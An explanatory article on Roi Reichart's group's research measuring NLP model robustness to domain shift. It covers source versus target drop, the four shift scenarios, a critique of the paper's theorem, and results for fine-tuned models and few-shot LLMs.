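# Roi Reichart's research on measuring NLP model robustness to domain shift

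## Domain shift and the choice of a reference point

In natural language processing (NLP), domain shift is a difference between the text a model learned a task from and the text people later use it on. A common example is in sentiment classification, the task of labelling a review as positive or negative. A company might train a classifier on book reviews, because so many come with star ratings, and then apply it to airline reviews. "Gripping" is praise for a novel but rarely appears in airline reviews, while "legroom" hardly ever appears in book reviews. The classifier would probably lose some accuracy. The size of the loss is hard to measure because it depends on the reference point, and there are two reasonable candidates.

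Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2024) set out to measure the loss from both in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*. Roi Reichart of the Technion, the Israel Institute of Technology, was the senior member of the team.

### Three scores

A domain is a body of text with its own topic, style or medium. Formally, it is a joint distribution over inputs and outputs, which here are reviews and their correct labels. The definition includes labels because two domains can differ in more than vocabulary. For example, one may contain more complaints than the other. The training data come from the source domain and the test data from the target domain. Domain robustness is how well a model maintains its performance when the two domains differ.

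The study evaluates fine-tuned and few-shot models. A fine-tuned model is pretrained on general text, and then its parameters are trained further on labelled examples of one task. A few-shot model is a large language model (LLM) that gets a few worked examples, called demonstrations, in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. Its source domain is the domain its demonstrations come from.

Three scores describe what happens to either kind of model. The first letter stands for the domain of the training data or demonstrations, the second for the domain of the test:

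- SS, source in-domain performance: book reviews for training, book reviews for the test.
- TT, target in-domain performance: airline reviews for both.
- ST, cross-domain performance: book reviews for training, airline reviews for the test.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that SS is 94% accuracy, ST is 85% and TT is 87%. The classifier scores nine points lower on airline reviews than in its source domain, a loss that Calderon and colleagues call the source drop. It scores two points lower than a classifier trained on airline reviews, a loss they call the target drop. The other seven points of the source drop would be lost even without a change of domain between training and test, because airline reviews are harder in this example.

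People use SS because it takes almost no extra work. Whoever trained the classifier already has some book reviews left over to test it on. TT needs a whole training set of labelled airline reviews, and a company that had one would probably have trained its classifier on that instead of on book reviews.

### From adapting models to measuring them

Reichart came to the question from domain adaptation, which means training a model on labelled data from one domain so that it works on another. He directs the NLP research group at the Technion and co-edits the journal *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, according to the Technion's *Reichart Roi* page. An older Technion page, *Roi Reichart*, lists a doctorate from the Hebrew University in 2010, postdoctoral years at MIT and Cambridge, and domain adaptation among his research subjects. He and Ari Rappoport had published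 work on adapting syntactic parsers in 2007.

The group's neural work on the problem begins with *Neural Structural Correspondence Learning for Domain Adaptation* (Ziser and Reichart, 2016). They assumed plenty of raw text from both domains but labels only in the source, a set-up known as unsupervised domain adaptation. Their method relies on pivot features, words such as "great" or "excellent" that are frequent in both domains and informative about the task. A neural network learns to predict which pivots a review contains from its other words. "Gripping" in a book review and "punctual" in an airline review both tend to appear with "excellent", so the network should represent the two reviews similarly, and a sentiment classifier trained on the source representations may also work on the target. Ziser and Reichart tested the method on 16 pairs of domains. Twelve were the ordered pairs among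 four types of Amazon product, including books, and the other four had social media blogs as the target.

Work of this kind ranks methods by their errors on the same target test set, so the choice of reference point does not affect the ranking. The 2023 study instead examined how much performance a model loses under domain shift before anyone tries to adapt it.

*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* first appeared as a preprint on 31 May 2023. Four revisions followed, one in July 2023, two in January 2024, and one on 20 April 2024. The paper, which has eight authors, came out in November 2024 in the *Findings* volume of EMNLP, one of the main NLP conferences.

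Calderon and colleagues begin by criticizing current research on domain robustness, which they say concentrates on challenge sets and "relies solely on the Source Drop". A challenge set is a test set built or selected to be hard for models. The two criticisms are connected because a challenge set usually has no training data of its own, so researchers cannot obtain TT and have only SS as a reference.

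### Transfer loss in 2011

As history, the complaint is too strong. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Sentiment Classification*, were already measuring from the target side, and they presented this as ordinary practice. They write e(S,T) for the error rate of a method trained on source S and tested on target T. Their reference is e_b(T,T), the error of a baseline trained and tested on the target. The baseline is a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that gives a weight to each word and two-word phrase and adds the weights up. The difference is the transfer loss:

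t(S,T) = e(S,T) − e_b(T,T)

Glorot and colleagues call this "the standard domain adaptation metric". By their account, then, the literature in which Reichart's group had worked for years did not rely solely on the source drop. Ziser and Reichart discuss the 2011 paper as a leading approach, but *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* does not cite it.

The transfer loss is not quite the target drop, though, because the baseline stays fixed whatever method is under test. Adding and subtracting the method's own in-domain error makes the difference visible:

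t(S,T) = [e(S,T) − e(T,T)] + [e(T,T) − e_b(T,T)]

The first bracket is what the method loses by training on the wrong domain, which is the target drop measured in errors instead of scores. The second compares the method with the linear baseline when both train on the target, so it has nothing to do with domain shift. If the method is much better than the baseline, the second bracket can be negative enough to make the total negative. On a benchmark of four product types, Glorot and colleagues found for every target one source from which their neural method had a negative transfer loss, meaning that it beat the linear classifier trained on the right domain despite being trained on the wrong one. They attributed this to the quality of their learned features. The shift may still have done harm, since the same method might have done better if trained on the target.

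The fixed baseline suited their purpose, because subtracting the same number from every competing method on a given pair of domains does not change their ranking. But measuring how a shift affects a particular model requires that model's own score on the target, which Calderon and colleagues use for TT.

Glorot and colleagues also saw a difficulty with averages. Besides the small benchmark they had a collection of over 340,000 Amazon reviews of 22 product types, and these were very unequal. Negative reviews made up about 8% of the training examples for music and 38% of those for software. If the test reviews have similar proportions, a classifier that answers "positive" every time gets about 8% of the music reviews wrong and 38% of the software reviews. A transfer loss of four points is then nearly half of that lazy classifier's whole error on music and about a tenth of it on software. A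 mean over all pairs treats the two losses as equal, and Glorot and colleagues judged such a mean "uninformative" for domains of differing difficulty. They proposed dividing instead of subtracting. The transfer ratio is

Q = (1/n) Σ e(S,T) / e_b(T,T)

where the sum runs over all n ordered pairs of different domains. An error that rises from 5% to 10% contributes a ratio of 2, while one that rises from 25% to 30% contributes 1.2, although each is a loss of five points.

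When the baseline makes very few errors, a few extra mistakes make the ratio very large, so one very easy target can dominate the mean. Still, the objection to averaging plain differences is fair, and it applies to the average drops that Calderon and colleagues report.

### A harder target inflates the gap

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) make the full case for a target reference in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that arise in real use, such as tumour slides from different hospitals and product reviews by different users. They examine the usual procedure of testing a model on held-out data from the training distribution, testing it again on the shifted data, and reporting the gap. This gap can reflect both the shift and a difference in difficulty, since the second test may be harder for any model, whatever data it was trained on.

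Koh and colleagues give the example of a dataset of wheat photographs in which the model has to find individual wheat heads. The training images come from Europe and the test images from North America. Farmers in some regions grow wheat more densely than in others, and densely packed heads are harder to tell apart. If the test regions are the dense ones, the score will fall, but a model trained on those regions would also score low. This drop in score therefore overstates the effect of the shift. Koh and colleagues recommend holding the test distribution fixed and varying only the training data.

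The direct way to measure performance within the target domain is to train on target data and test on other target data, which WILDS calls the test-to-test comparison (TT). WILDS used it for none of its ten datasets. For a fair comparison, the target training set must be as large as the source training set. Otherwise, the model trained on the target has a disadvantage unrelated to domains. In WILDS, the source training set typically held most of the data, and there was not enough target data to match it.

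Koh and colleagues instead used the mixed-to-test comparison, which replaces some of the source training examples with target examples, keeping the training set about the same size, and tests on the target alone. This again controls for the test distribution, but the model has to fit both domains at once and may therefore score below a true TT, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. Where even this was impractical, they used train-to-train, which is SS, or one of two looser arrangements. The table groups the ten datasets by the comparison used for their main results.

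| Comparison | Training data | Test data | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Target | Target | None |
| Mixed-to-test | Source and target | Target | Cell images, wheat, land use, poverty mapping |
| Train-to-train | Source | Source | Camera-trap animals, tumour slides, computer code |
| Average | Source | All groups pooled, set against the worst-off groups | Online comments, Amazon reviews |
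| Random split | Everything, shuffled | Everything, shuffled | Molecules |

Every dataset with a target-side reference consists of images. The two datasets of ordinary language, online comments and Amazon reviews, use the average comparison, which Koh and colleagues class as a special case of train-to-train. On the comments, accuracy was 92.2% on average and 56.0% for the worst-off demographic group. That gap is alarming, but the worst of several groups will nearly always fall below the average, and the comparison doesn't measure how much better a model trained for that group would do. The comparison for computer code is more reliable. The domains there are thousands of software repositories, which Koh and colleagues divided at random between training and test, so there is little reason to expect either set to be harder.

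Calderon and colleagues therefore have a better case about who measured what than the wording of their complaint suggests. WILDS, a prominent paper, had already argued for the target reference, but the researchers behind it had not managed to apply the argument to language. Calderon and colleagues cite WILDS as a benchmark limited to classification tasks and fine-tuned models, but not for this argument.

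WILDS also lends some support to the other half of the complaint, about hard test sets. Koh and colleagues included a dataset only if its shift caused a large drop in performance. For example, they tested sentiment classification across Amazon product categories, which is similar to the case of books and airlines, and left it out because performance did not fall appreciably. A benchmark chosen this way is useful for developing remedies, but it is a poor guide to how often an ordinary change of domain does serious damage.

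Glorot and colleagues had run every ordered pair of their 22 domains, but on only one task and against a fixed baseline. Koh and colleagues had described the right comparison in principle, but for most datasets they used an approximation or a source-side figure. In 2023, Calderon and colleagues combined the two approaches for the first time, scoring the same model against both references on seven tasks and using every domain of a task as both source and target. For a task with four domains, this means training a model four times, once per domain, and testing each version on all four. This produces sixteen scores, of which twelve are cross-domain and four are in-domain. The in-domain scores serve as SS in some comparisons and as TT in others.

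Such a grid needs labelled training data in every domain, which WILDS lacked, so the study is restricted to domains that are already well annotated. This restriction matters less for few-shot models. A prompt holds only a few demonstrations, so measuring TT for an LLM requires only a few labelled airline reviews beyond the test set already needed to measure ST.

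## Source drop, target drop and the four kinds of shift

The source drop (SD) and the target drop (TD) subtract the same cross-domain score from two different reference scores:

SD = SS − ST

TD = TT − ST

Both formulas assume a score for which higher is better, such as accuracy, so a positive drop is a loss and a negative drop is a gain. The seven points that separated the two drops in the example of book and airline reviews, nine against two, are the in-domain difference:

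IDD = SS − TT

It is positive when the target domain is harder than the source domain. "Harder" here means only that the model scores lower in that domain even after training in it. The cause may be difficult language, careless labelling or a small training set.

Adding and subtracting TT in the definition of the source drop connects the three quantities:

SD = SS − ST = (TT − ST) + (SS − TT) = TD + IDD

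This equation holds for every shift and every model because it is only arithmetic. It splits the source drop into a part due to training on the wrong domain and a part that would remain after training on the right one. The preprint of *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* has a sign error in the rearranged equation, giving TD = IDD − SD instead of TD = SD − IDD. For the airline reviews, the error would make the target drop 7 − 9 = −2, a gain of two points instead of a loss.

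### Equal averages, unequal shifts

Calderon and colleagues use a toy example to explain how the two drops are related. Its three domains, here called A, B and C, have in-domain scores of 90, 80 and 70. Each domain can be the source for the other two, which makes six shifts. The cross-domain scores in the table below are invented, but they give the same averages as the original example.

| Shift | SS | ST | TT | SD | TD | IDD |
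|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| A to C | 90 | 72 | 70 | 18 | −2 | 20 |
| B to C | 80 | 68 | 70 | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| B to A | 80 | 86 | 90 | −6 | 4 | −10 |
| C to A | 70 | 82 | 90 | −12 | 8 | −20 |
| C to B | 70 | 82 | 80 | −12 | −2 | −10 |
| Mean | 80 | 77.5 | 80 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

The mean source drop and the mean target drop are both 2.5. This is the average drop, or the mean in-domain score (80) minus the mean cross-domain score (77.5). The two means must be equal because every domain appears twice in both the SS and TT columns, so the columns contain the same numbers in a different order. With n domains, each would appear n − 1 times in each column.

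The total source drop already equals the total target drop for any shift taken together with its reverse. The target is ten points harder than the source from A to B and ten points easier from B to A, so the in-domain differences cancel. The source drops for this pair are 15 and −6, and the target drops are 5 and 4, so both add up to 9.

When every domain serves as both source and target, reporting the average target drop alongside the average source drop therefore adds no information. The target drop is still useful for examining single shifts, selected groups of shifts and the spread of the results.

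The first three rows of the table are the shifts to a harder domain. Their mean source drop is 15 points. Their mean target drop is about 1.7 points, which is how much training on the target domain would have raised the model's scores on average. The remaining 13.3 points of the source drop are the mean in-domain difference. Someone who saw only the source drops would wrongly conclude that the model handles new domains badly.

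For the three shifts to an easier domain, the mean source drop is −10, so the model seems to benefit from the change. The mean target drop is about 3.3, twice as large as for the shifts to harder domains. In this example, only the shifts to harder domains hurt performance when it is measured by source drop, but the shifts to easier domains hurt it more when it is measured by target drop.

Testing only on challenge sets is like using only the first three rows, because the targets are hard by design and there are no reverse shifts to cancel the in-domain differences. The same applies to any benchmark that, like WILDS, includes only shifts with a large drop. Averaging over more such shifts does not help, because the in-domain differences mostly have the same sign.

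The worst drop is the largest source drop or target drop among all pairs of domains in a task. The worst source drop and the worst target drop can differ in size and come from different pairs. In the table, the worst source drop is 18, from A to C, and the worst target drop is 8, from C to A. The shift from A to C has a target drop of −2, so training on the target domain would have slightly lowered the score, even though this shift has the largest source drop.

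### Four scenarios

The signs of the two drops give four possible combinations, which Calderon and colleagues name as follows.

| Scenario | SD | TD | Order of the scores | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Positive | Positive | ST is below both SS and TT | A to B |
| Observed | Positive | Negative | TT < ST < SS | A to C |
| Unobserved | Negative | Positive | SS < ST < TT | C to A |
| No Challenge | Negative | Negative | ST is above both SS and TT | C to B |

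The preprint has a second sign slip in its inequalities for No Challenge. Both drops have to be negative, as in the table.

The Classic scenario is what people usually mean by domain shift. A model trained on A scores 90 on A but 75 on B, where a model trained on B would have scored 80. This is a reason to collect labelled data from B, although training on it would recover only five of the 15 points lost.

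In the Observed scenario, a model scores lower on the target than on the source, but a model trained on the target would score lower still. This can happen only when the target is harder than the source, since ST must be below SS and above TT. When a model trained on A is tested on C, its score falls from 90 to 72, but a model trained on C would score 70. A team that responded to the 18-point fall by buying labelled data from C and training on that instead would lose another two points.

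The Unobserved scenario is the opposite case, and it requires an easier target. A model trained on C scores 70 on C and 82 on A, but a model trained on A scores 90 on A, so training on C instead of A lowers the score by eight points. Someone with only SS for comparison would see a 12-point gain and have no reason to look for this loss.

A model trained on C scores 70 on C and 82 on B, while a model trained on B scores 80 on B. This is a No Challenge shift because the model trained on C scores higher on the target domain than on its source domain, and higher than a model trained on the target.

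A negative target drop means that a model trained on source data scores higher on the target domain than one trained on target data. Calderon and colleagues illustrate this with school and graduate mathematics. Suppose one copy of a model is trained on school problems and another on graduate problems, and both are tested on graduate problems. The first copy will score far lower than it does on school problems, so its source drop is large. The second copy may do even worse if graduate problems are too hard for it to learn much from, while the first copy learned some algebra from the school problems. With invented scores of 90 for SS, 30 for ST and 25 for TT, the source drop is 60 and the target drop is −5.

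A real case came close to this. Hase (2024), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data*, a post for the research institute Ai2, reported that language models trained on third-grade questions scored almost as well on college-level science and technology questions as models trained on college questions. The target drop was small but still positive. Hase also points out that experts often get very hard questions wrong, which suggests another way for the target drop to become negative. If the hard training set contains many wrong answers, the model trained on it is at a disadvantage unrelated to its domain. A target training set that is too small has the same effect, which is why WILDS required equal sizes.

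So a negative target drop may mean that TT is a poor reference rather than that the model is robust. More or better target data could raise TT and turn an Observed shift into a Classic one without any change in the model under test.

The scenarios also do not account for the size of a drop. A target drop of −0.1 counts the same as one of −10, although the first could easily be chance. On a test set of 1,000 reviews, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points from sampling alone, so a drop of one or two points may well have the wrong sign. The target drop is slightly less affected because its two scores come from the same test set, so an unlucky selection of difficult reviews tends to lower both and partly cancels in the subtraction. Sampling errors in the source drop do not cancel because its two scores come from different test sets.

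### Which drop varies more

The two drops have the same mean over a full set of shifts, so the interesting difference is in their spread. If a model always scores three points less than a model trained on the target (ST = TT − 3), its target drop is 3 for every shift, and its source drop is 3 + IDD, which varies with the difficulty of the target. If the model instead always scores three points less than it does on its source domain (ST = SS − 3), its source drop is 3 for every shift, and its target drop, 3 − IDD, varies. Real models fall somewhere between these two extremes.

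Theorem 1 in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* turns this into a general result. It treats SS, TT and ST as random quantities that take new values with each randomly drawn shift, and it presents these conditions as equivalent, so that if one holds, they all do:

- ST covaries more with TT than with SS. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, so this means that cross-domain scores follow the target more closely than the source.
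- IDD explains more of SD than of TD.
- SD has a larger variance than TD. Variance is the mean squared distance from the mean.
- The mean absolute value of SD is larger than that of TD.

The equivalence of the covariance and variance conditions follows from the formula for the variance of a difference. SS and TT have the same variance, v, because they run over the same in-domain scores. Therefore

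Var(SD) = v + Var(ST) − 2 Cov(SS, ST)

Var(TD) = v + Var(ST) − 2 Cov(TT, ST)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

Var(SD) − Var(TD) = 2 [Cov(TT, ST) − Cov(SS, ST)]

Both sides have the same sign, so SD varies more than TD if and only if ST covaries more with TT than with SS. In the table above, the covariance of ST is 46.7 with TT and −28.3 with SS. The difference is 75, and twice that is 150, which equals the variance of SD (163.25) minus the variance of TD (13.25).

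The condition about explanation needs one more step. "Explains" has its statistical meaning here: it refers to the part of a drop's variance that a straight line in IDD accounts for. Let the best-fitting line for the source drop be

SD = α + β · IDD + e

where α and β are constants and e is the remainder that the line misses. Subtracting IDD from both sides gives the best-fitting line for the target drop:

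TD = α + (β − 1) · IDD + e

The remainder e is the same in both. So the two drops have exactly the same amount of unexplained variance, and any difference between their variances comes from IDD:

Var(SD) = β² · Var(IDD) + Var(e)

Var(TD) = (1 − β)² · Var(IDD) + Var(e)

When β is greater than one half, SD has a larger variance than TD, and IDD explains a larger share of the variance of SD than of TD. In the toy example, β is 0.875, and IDD explains about 94% of the variance of SD and 24% of the variance of TD.

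Comparing the two drops matters more than looking at either percentage alone, because IDD is part of SD by definition and will usually explain some of it. If a model's cross-domain score is 75 for every shift, the score follows neither domain, so β is exactly one half and IDD explains equal shares of both drops. Those shares are 50% each if SS and TT are independent. Finding that IDD explains half of the source drop is therefore not by itself evidence that cross-domain scores follow the target.

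### Drawing domains from a finite set

Calderon and colleagues assume that SS and TT, the in-domain scores of the source and target, are independent, so knowing one gives no information about the other. This would hold if every shift drew two domains at random from an unlimited supply, but a real task has a fixed set of n domains and a shift needs two different ones. For example, if the source is the easiest domain, the target has to be harder.

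The size of this dependence is easy to work out. The distances of all n in-domain scores from their mean add up to zero. If the source is d points above the mean, the distances of the other n − 1 domains must add up to −d, so the target is on average d/(n − 1) points below the mean. Because SS and TT have the same variance, this slope is also their correlation:

Corr(SS, TT) = −1/(n − 1)

For three domains the correlation is −1/2. In the toy example, a source with a score of 90 is ten points above the mean of 80, and its two possible targets, 80 and 70, average 75, five points below the mean. With four domains the correlation is −1/3, and it approaches zero as the number of domains grows.

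The first three conditions are still equivalent, because the proof above uses the equal variances of SS and TT but not their independence. Their covariance does not appear in the formula for either drop's variance, since SD contains no TT and TD contains no SS. The only other requirement is that the domains are not all equally hard, because otherwise IDD would always be zero and could not explain anything.

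The dependence does change the percentages, however, because it makes the variance of IDD n/(n − 1) times what it would be under independence. For the model that always scores 75, the share of each drop that IDD explains becomes n/(2(n − 1)), which is two thirds with four domains and three quarters with three, instead of one half. So on tasks with few domains, a high percentage for the source drop means even less without the figure for the target drop.

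### The gap in the fourth condition

The theorem's weak point is its condition on absolute values, which Calderon and colleagues state for mean absolute drops but prove for mean squares. The condition is correct for squares because the mean square of any quantity is its variance plus the square of its mean. SD and TD have the same mean, so the one with the larger variance also has the larger mean square. A larger mean square does not guarantee a larger mean absolute value, because squaring gives extra weight to a few large values.

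For example, one drop could be 1 half the time and −1 the other half, while another could be 0 seven times in eight and otherwise 3 or −3, equally often. Both have a mean of zero.

| Drop | Mean square | Mean absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 or −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 or −3 one time in eight, otherwise 0 | 9/8 | 3/8 |

The second drop has the larger mean square but the smaller mean absolute value, so a proof about one measure does not apply to the other.

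The theorem fails when every shift is Classic, which is a very ordinary situation. All drops are then positive, so the mean absolute source drop and the mean absolute target drop both equal the average drop. Suppose two domains have in-domain scores of 90 and 88. A model trained on the first scores 85 on the second, and a model trained on the second scores 87 on the first. The source drops are 5 and 1, and the target drops are both 3. The mean absolute value is 3 in both cases, even though only the source drop varies.

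To fix this, the fourth condition should compare mean squares, or their square roots, which are in points like the drops. In the toy example, the square roots are about 13.0 for SD and 4.4 for TD. The mean absolute values, 12.5 and 3.8, happen to be in the same order, but they do not follow from the variances and have to be measured separately.

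## What the experiments found for fine-tuned models and LLMs

Calderon and colleagues assembled seven tasks in which every domain has its own labelled training data.

| Task | Domains | Training examples per domain |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | Appliances, beauty, books, games, software, airlines | 10,000 |
| Natural language inference | Fiction, government, *Slate* magazine, telephone, travel | 50,000 |
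| Aspect-based sentiment analysis | Devices, laptops, restaurants, services, MAMS | 2,000 |
| Question answering | Geography, history, philosophy, science, society, technology | 9,000 |
| Question generation | The same six | 7,500 |
| Summarization | Drugs, fitness, a video game, politics, relationships | 10,000 |
| Title generation | Beauty, books, DVDs, kitchen, sports, wireless | 17,500 |

In natural language inference, a model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, it identifies the things a reviewer has an opinion about, such as a laptop's battery, and labels each opinion positive, negative or neutral. In question generation, it is given a Wikipedia passage and an answer, and generates the question. The summaries are the "TL;DR" lines that Reddit users add to their own posts, and the titles are the ones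 Amazon customers gave their reviews.

To isolate topic, the benchmark also controls several other differences between domains within each task, although style and syntax usually change with topic. All domains have the same number of training examples, which is the condition WILDS set for a fair target reference. Classification labels have the same proportions in every domain, and in question answering 20% of the questions have no answer in the passage. In the three text-generation tasks, the outputs have similar lengths across domains.

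Twelve of the 21 models are fine-tuned and have 60 million to 737 million parameters. The other nine are LLMs with at least 7 billion parameters where the size is public. The study reports over 14,000 domain shifts, but the benchmark has only 180 ordered pairs of different domains, so the total must count each pair once for every model and setting.

### Scores and sampling error

The four tasks with definite answers use F1, which combines precision and recall. If a set of reviews contains 16 aspects and a model marks ten, eight of them correctly, its precision is 8/10, its recall is 8/16, and its F1 is their harmonic mean, about 62%. When sentiment labels are equally common, F1 is usually close to accuracy.

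The three writing tasks use BERTScore, which measures how close the model's text is to one reference text. A neural network represents the words of both texts as vectors, and each word is matched with the most similar word in the other text. The similarities give a precision, a recall and an F1. A one-point difference in BERTScore is not comparable to a one-point difference in accuracy. A low BERTScore also doesn't necessarily mean the writing is bad, since Calderon and colleagues read some of the LLMs' outputs and found them as good as the references or better.

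Because calls to commercial LLMs cost money, the few-shot tests used only three domains per task and 200 test examples per domain. At 90% accuracy, the standard error of a domain's score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2.1 points. The difference between two scores from separate sets of 200 examples would have a standard error of 3 points. Testing both systems on the same examples reduces this error, because only examples that one system gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. With ten such examples, the standard error is about √10 / 200, or 1.6 points. The average score over the three domains uses 600 examples and has a standard error of about 1.2 points.

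*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* presents the fine-tuned and few-shot scores as results on the same examples. But in four tasks, the fine-tuned models' worst drops match those from the full test sets to a tenth of a point, which would be unlikely if they came from a small sample. The fine-tuned scores may come from the full sets. If so, reusing the same examples helps only when comparing the LLMs' scores with one another.

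### Fine-tuned models

Each fine-tuned model's settings were chosen using only validation data from the source domain. The table gives results for two large models per task across all domains. In each cell, the first number is for RoBERTa-large and the second is for DeBERTa-large, except in the writing tasks, where the first is for T5-large and the second is for BART-large.

| Task | Average drop | Worst source drop | Worst target drop |
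|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 3.0 / 2.1 | 13.9 / 9.6 | 19.8 / 10.2 |
| Natural language inference | 1.5 / 1.5 | 4.8 / 5.5 | 2.9 / 3.1 |
| Aspect-based sentiment analysis | 23.9 / 21.8 | 35.3 / 35.5 | 32.4 / 34.5 |
| Question answering | 0.3 / 0.4 | 6.0 / 6.3 | 2.5 / 2.7 |
| Question generation | 0.1 / 0.0 | 4.3 / 4.4 | 1.2 / 0.8 |
| Summarization | 1.0 / 0.7 | 4.6 / 5.0 | 2.6 / 1.9 |
| Title generation | 1.3 / 1.2 | 6.8 / 6.6 | 5.1 / 4.6 |

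The average drops are small except in aspect-based sentiment analysis. A small average can still include a large drop on a particular domain shift. In sentiment analysis, RoBERTa-large loses 3 points on average, but on one shift it scores almost 20 points below the same model trained on the target domain.

The two tasks with the largest average drops are also the two that combine separately built datasets. Sentiment analysis adds a collection of airline reviews to reviews of five types of Amazon product. Aspect-based sentiment analysis adds MAMS, which the title of a 2019 paper introduced as a "challenge dataset", to data from the SemEval competitions. Calderon and colleagues wanted to avoid challenge sets and shifts between datasets with different annotation guidelines. Two teams of annotators can easily disagree about what counts as an aspect, and a model trained on one team's labels will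 then lose points on the other's even if the topic stays the same. Some of the 22 to 24 points may come from this, but it isn't possible to tell how many from the results.

Airline reviews may have a similar effect. They are involved in 10 of the 30 shifts among the six sentiment domains, but in four of the six shifts among the three domains used in the few-shot tests. DeBERTa-large's average drop is 3.8 points across those three domains, compared with 2.1 across all six. If shifts with airlines have one typical drop and all other shifts another, these averages imply a drop of about 5.5 points with airlines and less than half a point without. This rough estimate fits what Koh and colleagues saw when they left Amazon product categories out of WILDS.

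In question answering and question generation, the domain shift is closest to a pure change of topic. All the text is from Wikipedia and all the questions come from one project; human annotators only sorted the articles by subject. The average drops on these two tasks are under half a point. Calderon and colleagues argue that if domain shift does harm under their controlled conditions, it must do more in messier ones. This is plausible, but the most severe harm in their results occurred where the control was weakest.

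### Few-shot LLMs

In the main few-shot tests, each LLM received an instruction and four random demonstrations from the source domain. The next table compares GPT-4 with a large fine-tuned model, chosen for each task by its score on source validation data. All the models date from 2023 or earlier. The paper says its results for OpenAI's models are "correct as of January 2023", but that date cannot be right for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. January 2024 is more likely, since two revisions of the preprint appeared that month.

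| Task | Fine-tuned, in-domain | Fine-tuned, cross-domain | GPT-4, in-domain | GPT-4, cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 95.5 | 91.7 | 95.2 | 94.7 |
| Natural language inference | 91.0 | 89.0 | 87.0 | 86.0 |
| Aspect-based sentiment analysis | 74.4 | 47.2 | 51.0 | 47.9 |
| Question answering | 83.7 | 83.5 | 71.0 | 71.1 |
| Question generation | 77.7 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 75.8 |
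| Summarization | 63.2 | 62.0 | 64.1 | 64.0 |
| Title generation | 65.1 | 63.2 | 58.0 | 57.9 |

According to the abstract, few-shot LLMs "often surpass" fine-tuned models cross-domain. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both do so in the same three of the seven tasks: sentiment analysis, aspect-based sentiment analysis and summarization. GPT-4's lead in aspect-based sentiment analysis is 0.7 points, too small to mean much with 600 examples. In the other four tasks, the fine-tuned model does better even after a change of domain, by 12 points in question answering.

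The paper also says that fine-tuned models beat every non-GPT model both in-domain and cross-domain, but the cross-domain scores in its table contradict this. Llama-2-70b, an open model from Meta, scores 93.9 in sentiment analysis against 91.7 for the fine-tuned model, and 48.6 against 47.2 in aspect-based sentiment analysis. Orca-13b also beats the fine-tuned model in both tasks, and NeuralChat does in sentiment analysis, though by small margins.

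GPT-4's average drop is smaller than the fine-tuned model's in six tasks and the same in question generation. But a model with a small drop can still score poorly. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, the fine-tuned model loses 27 points and GPT-4 only 3, yet they end up with the same score because GPT-4's in-domain score was already low. Four demonstrations are probably too few to convey a dataset's conventions about what to mark, so GPT-4's score drops little when they come from a different dataset.

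### Source domain anchoring

Calderon and colleagues attribute the smaller drops to weaker "source domain anchoring". Fine-tuning fits a model to thousands of source examples and their peculiarities, while four demonstrations in a prompt should make it much less dependent on the source domain.

The explanation is reasonable, but the experiment does not separate it from other possible causes. GPT-4 differs from DeBERTa-large in size and pretraining as well as in how it learns the task. Its pretraining data may also have included some of these public datasets, a possibility the paper raises for modern models in general. Prompting did not always give small drops. In natural language inference, Mistral-7b lost 3.2 points on average, compared with 2.0 for the fine-tuned model.

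An LLM's accuracy can also depend heavily on the topic of its demonstrations. In *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection*, Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2024) gave LLMs five demonstrations and asked them to tell two genres apart, such as news and reviews. GPT-4o was right 90.4% of the time when the demonstrations shared the topic of the test texts. On the same texts, its accuracy was 68.8% when the demonstrations were as far from that topic as possible, a target drop of almost 22 points.

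The prompts probably account for much of the contrast. Calderon and colleagues stated the task and listed the permitted labels. Roussinov and colleagues deliberately did not describe the classes, so the model had to infer from the demonstrations what distinguished them and could easily settle on topic. Telling GPT-4o to focus on style and purpose and ignore topic raised its accuracy to 76.0%. In a second task, detecting machine-written text, similar instructions raised accuracy from 65.2% to 85.2%, slightly above its score with on-topic demonstrations. A model thus seems to rely more on the demonstrations when the prompt explains less of the task.

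### What changes the drop

Larger fine-tuned models mostly had higher scores and smaller drops. From RoBERTa-base to RoBERTa-large, the average drop fell from 3.5 to 3.0 points in sentiment analysis and from 2.6 to 1.5 in natural language inference. Few-shot models showed a similar but less regular trend. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, had found no such benefit when they trained BERT and ALBERT models of several sizes on short expert film reviews and tested them on long amateur ones. However, they measured the source drop on a single shift, which is weaker evidence about the effect of size than an average over all pairs, and their models came from different families.

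More source training data raised both in-domain and cross-domain scores. In classification, the worst drops shrank while the average drop hardly changed. In summarization and title generation, the drops grew because the in-domain score rose faster. In those two tasks, anyone who chose the training set with the smallest drop would end up with less data and a model that scores worse on both domains.

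Adding demonstrations had much the same effect on LLMs, usually raising both scores, except in sentiment analysis, and leaving the drop unchanged or slightly larger. GPT-3.5 often did worse with one demonstration than with none, perhaps because it repeated the demonstration's label. Choosing source demonstrations that resembled the test example did not help either. Sometimes these demonstrations all had the same label, which the LLM then gave to the test example.

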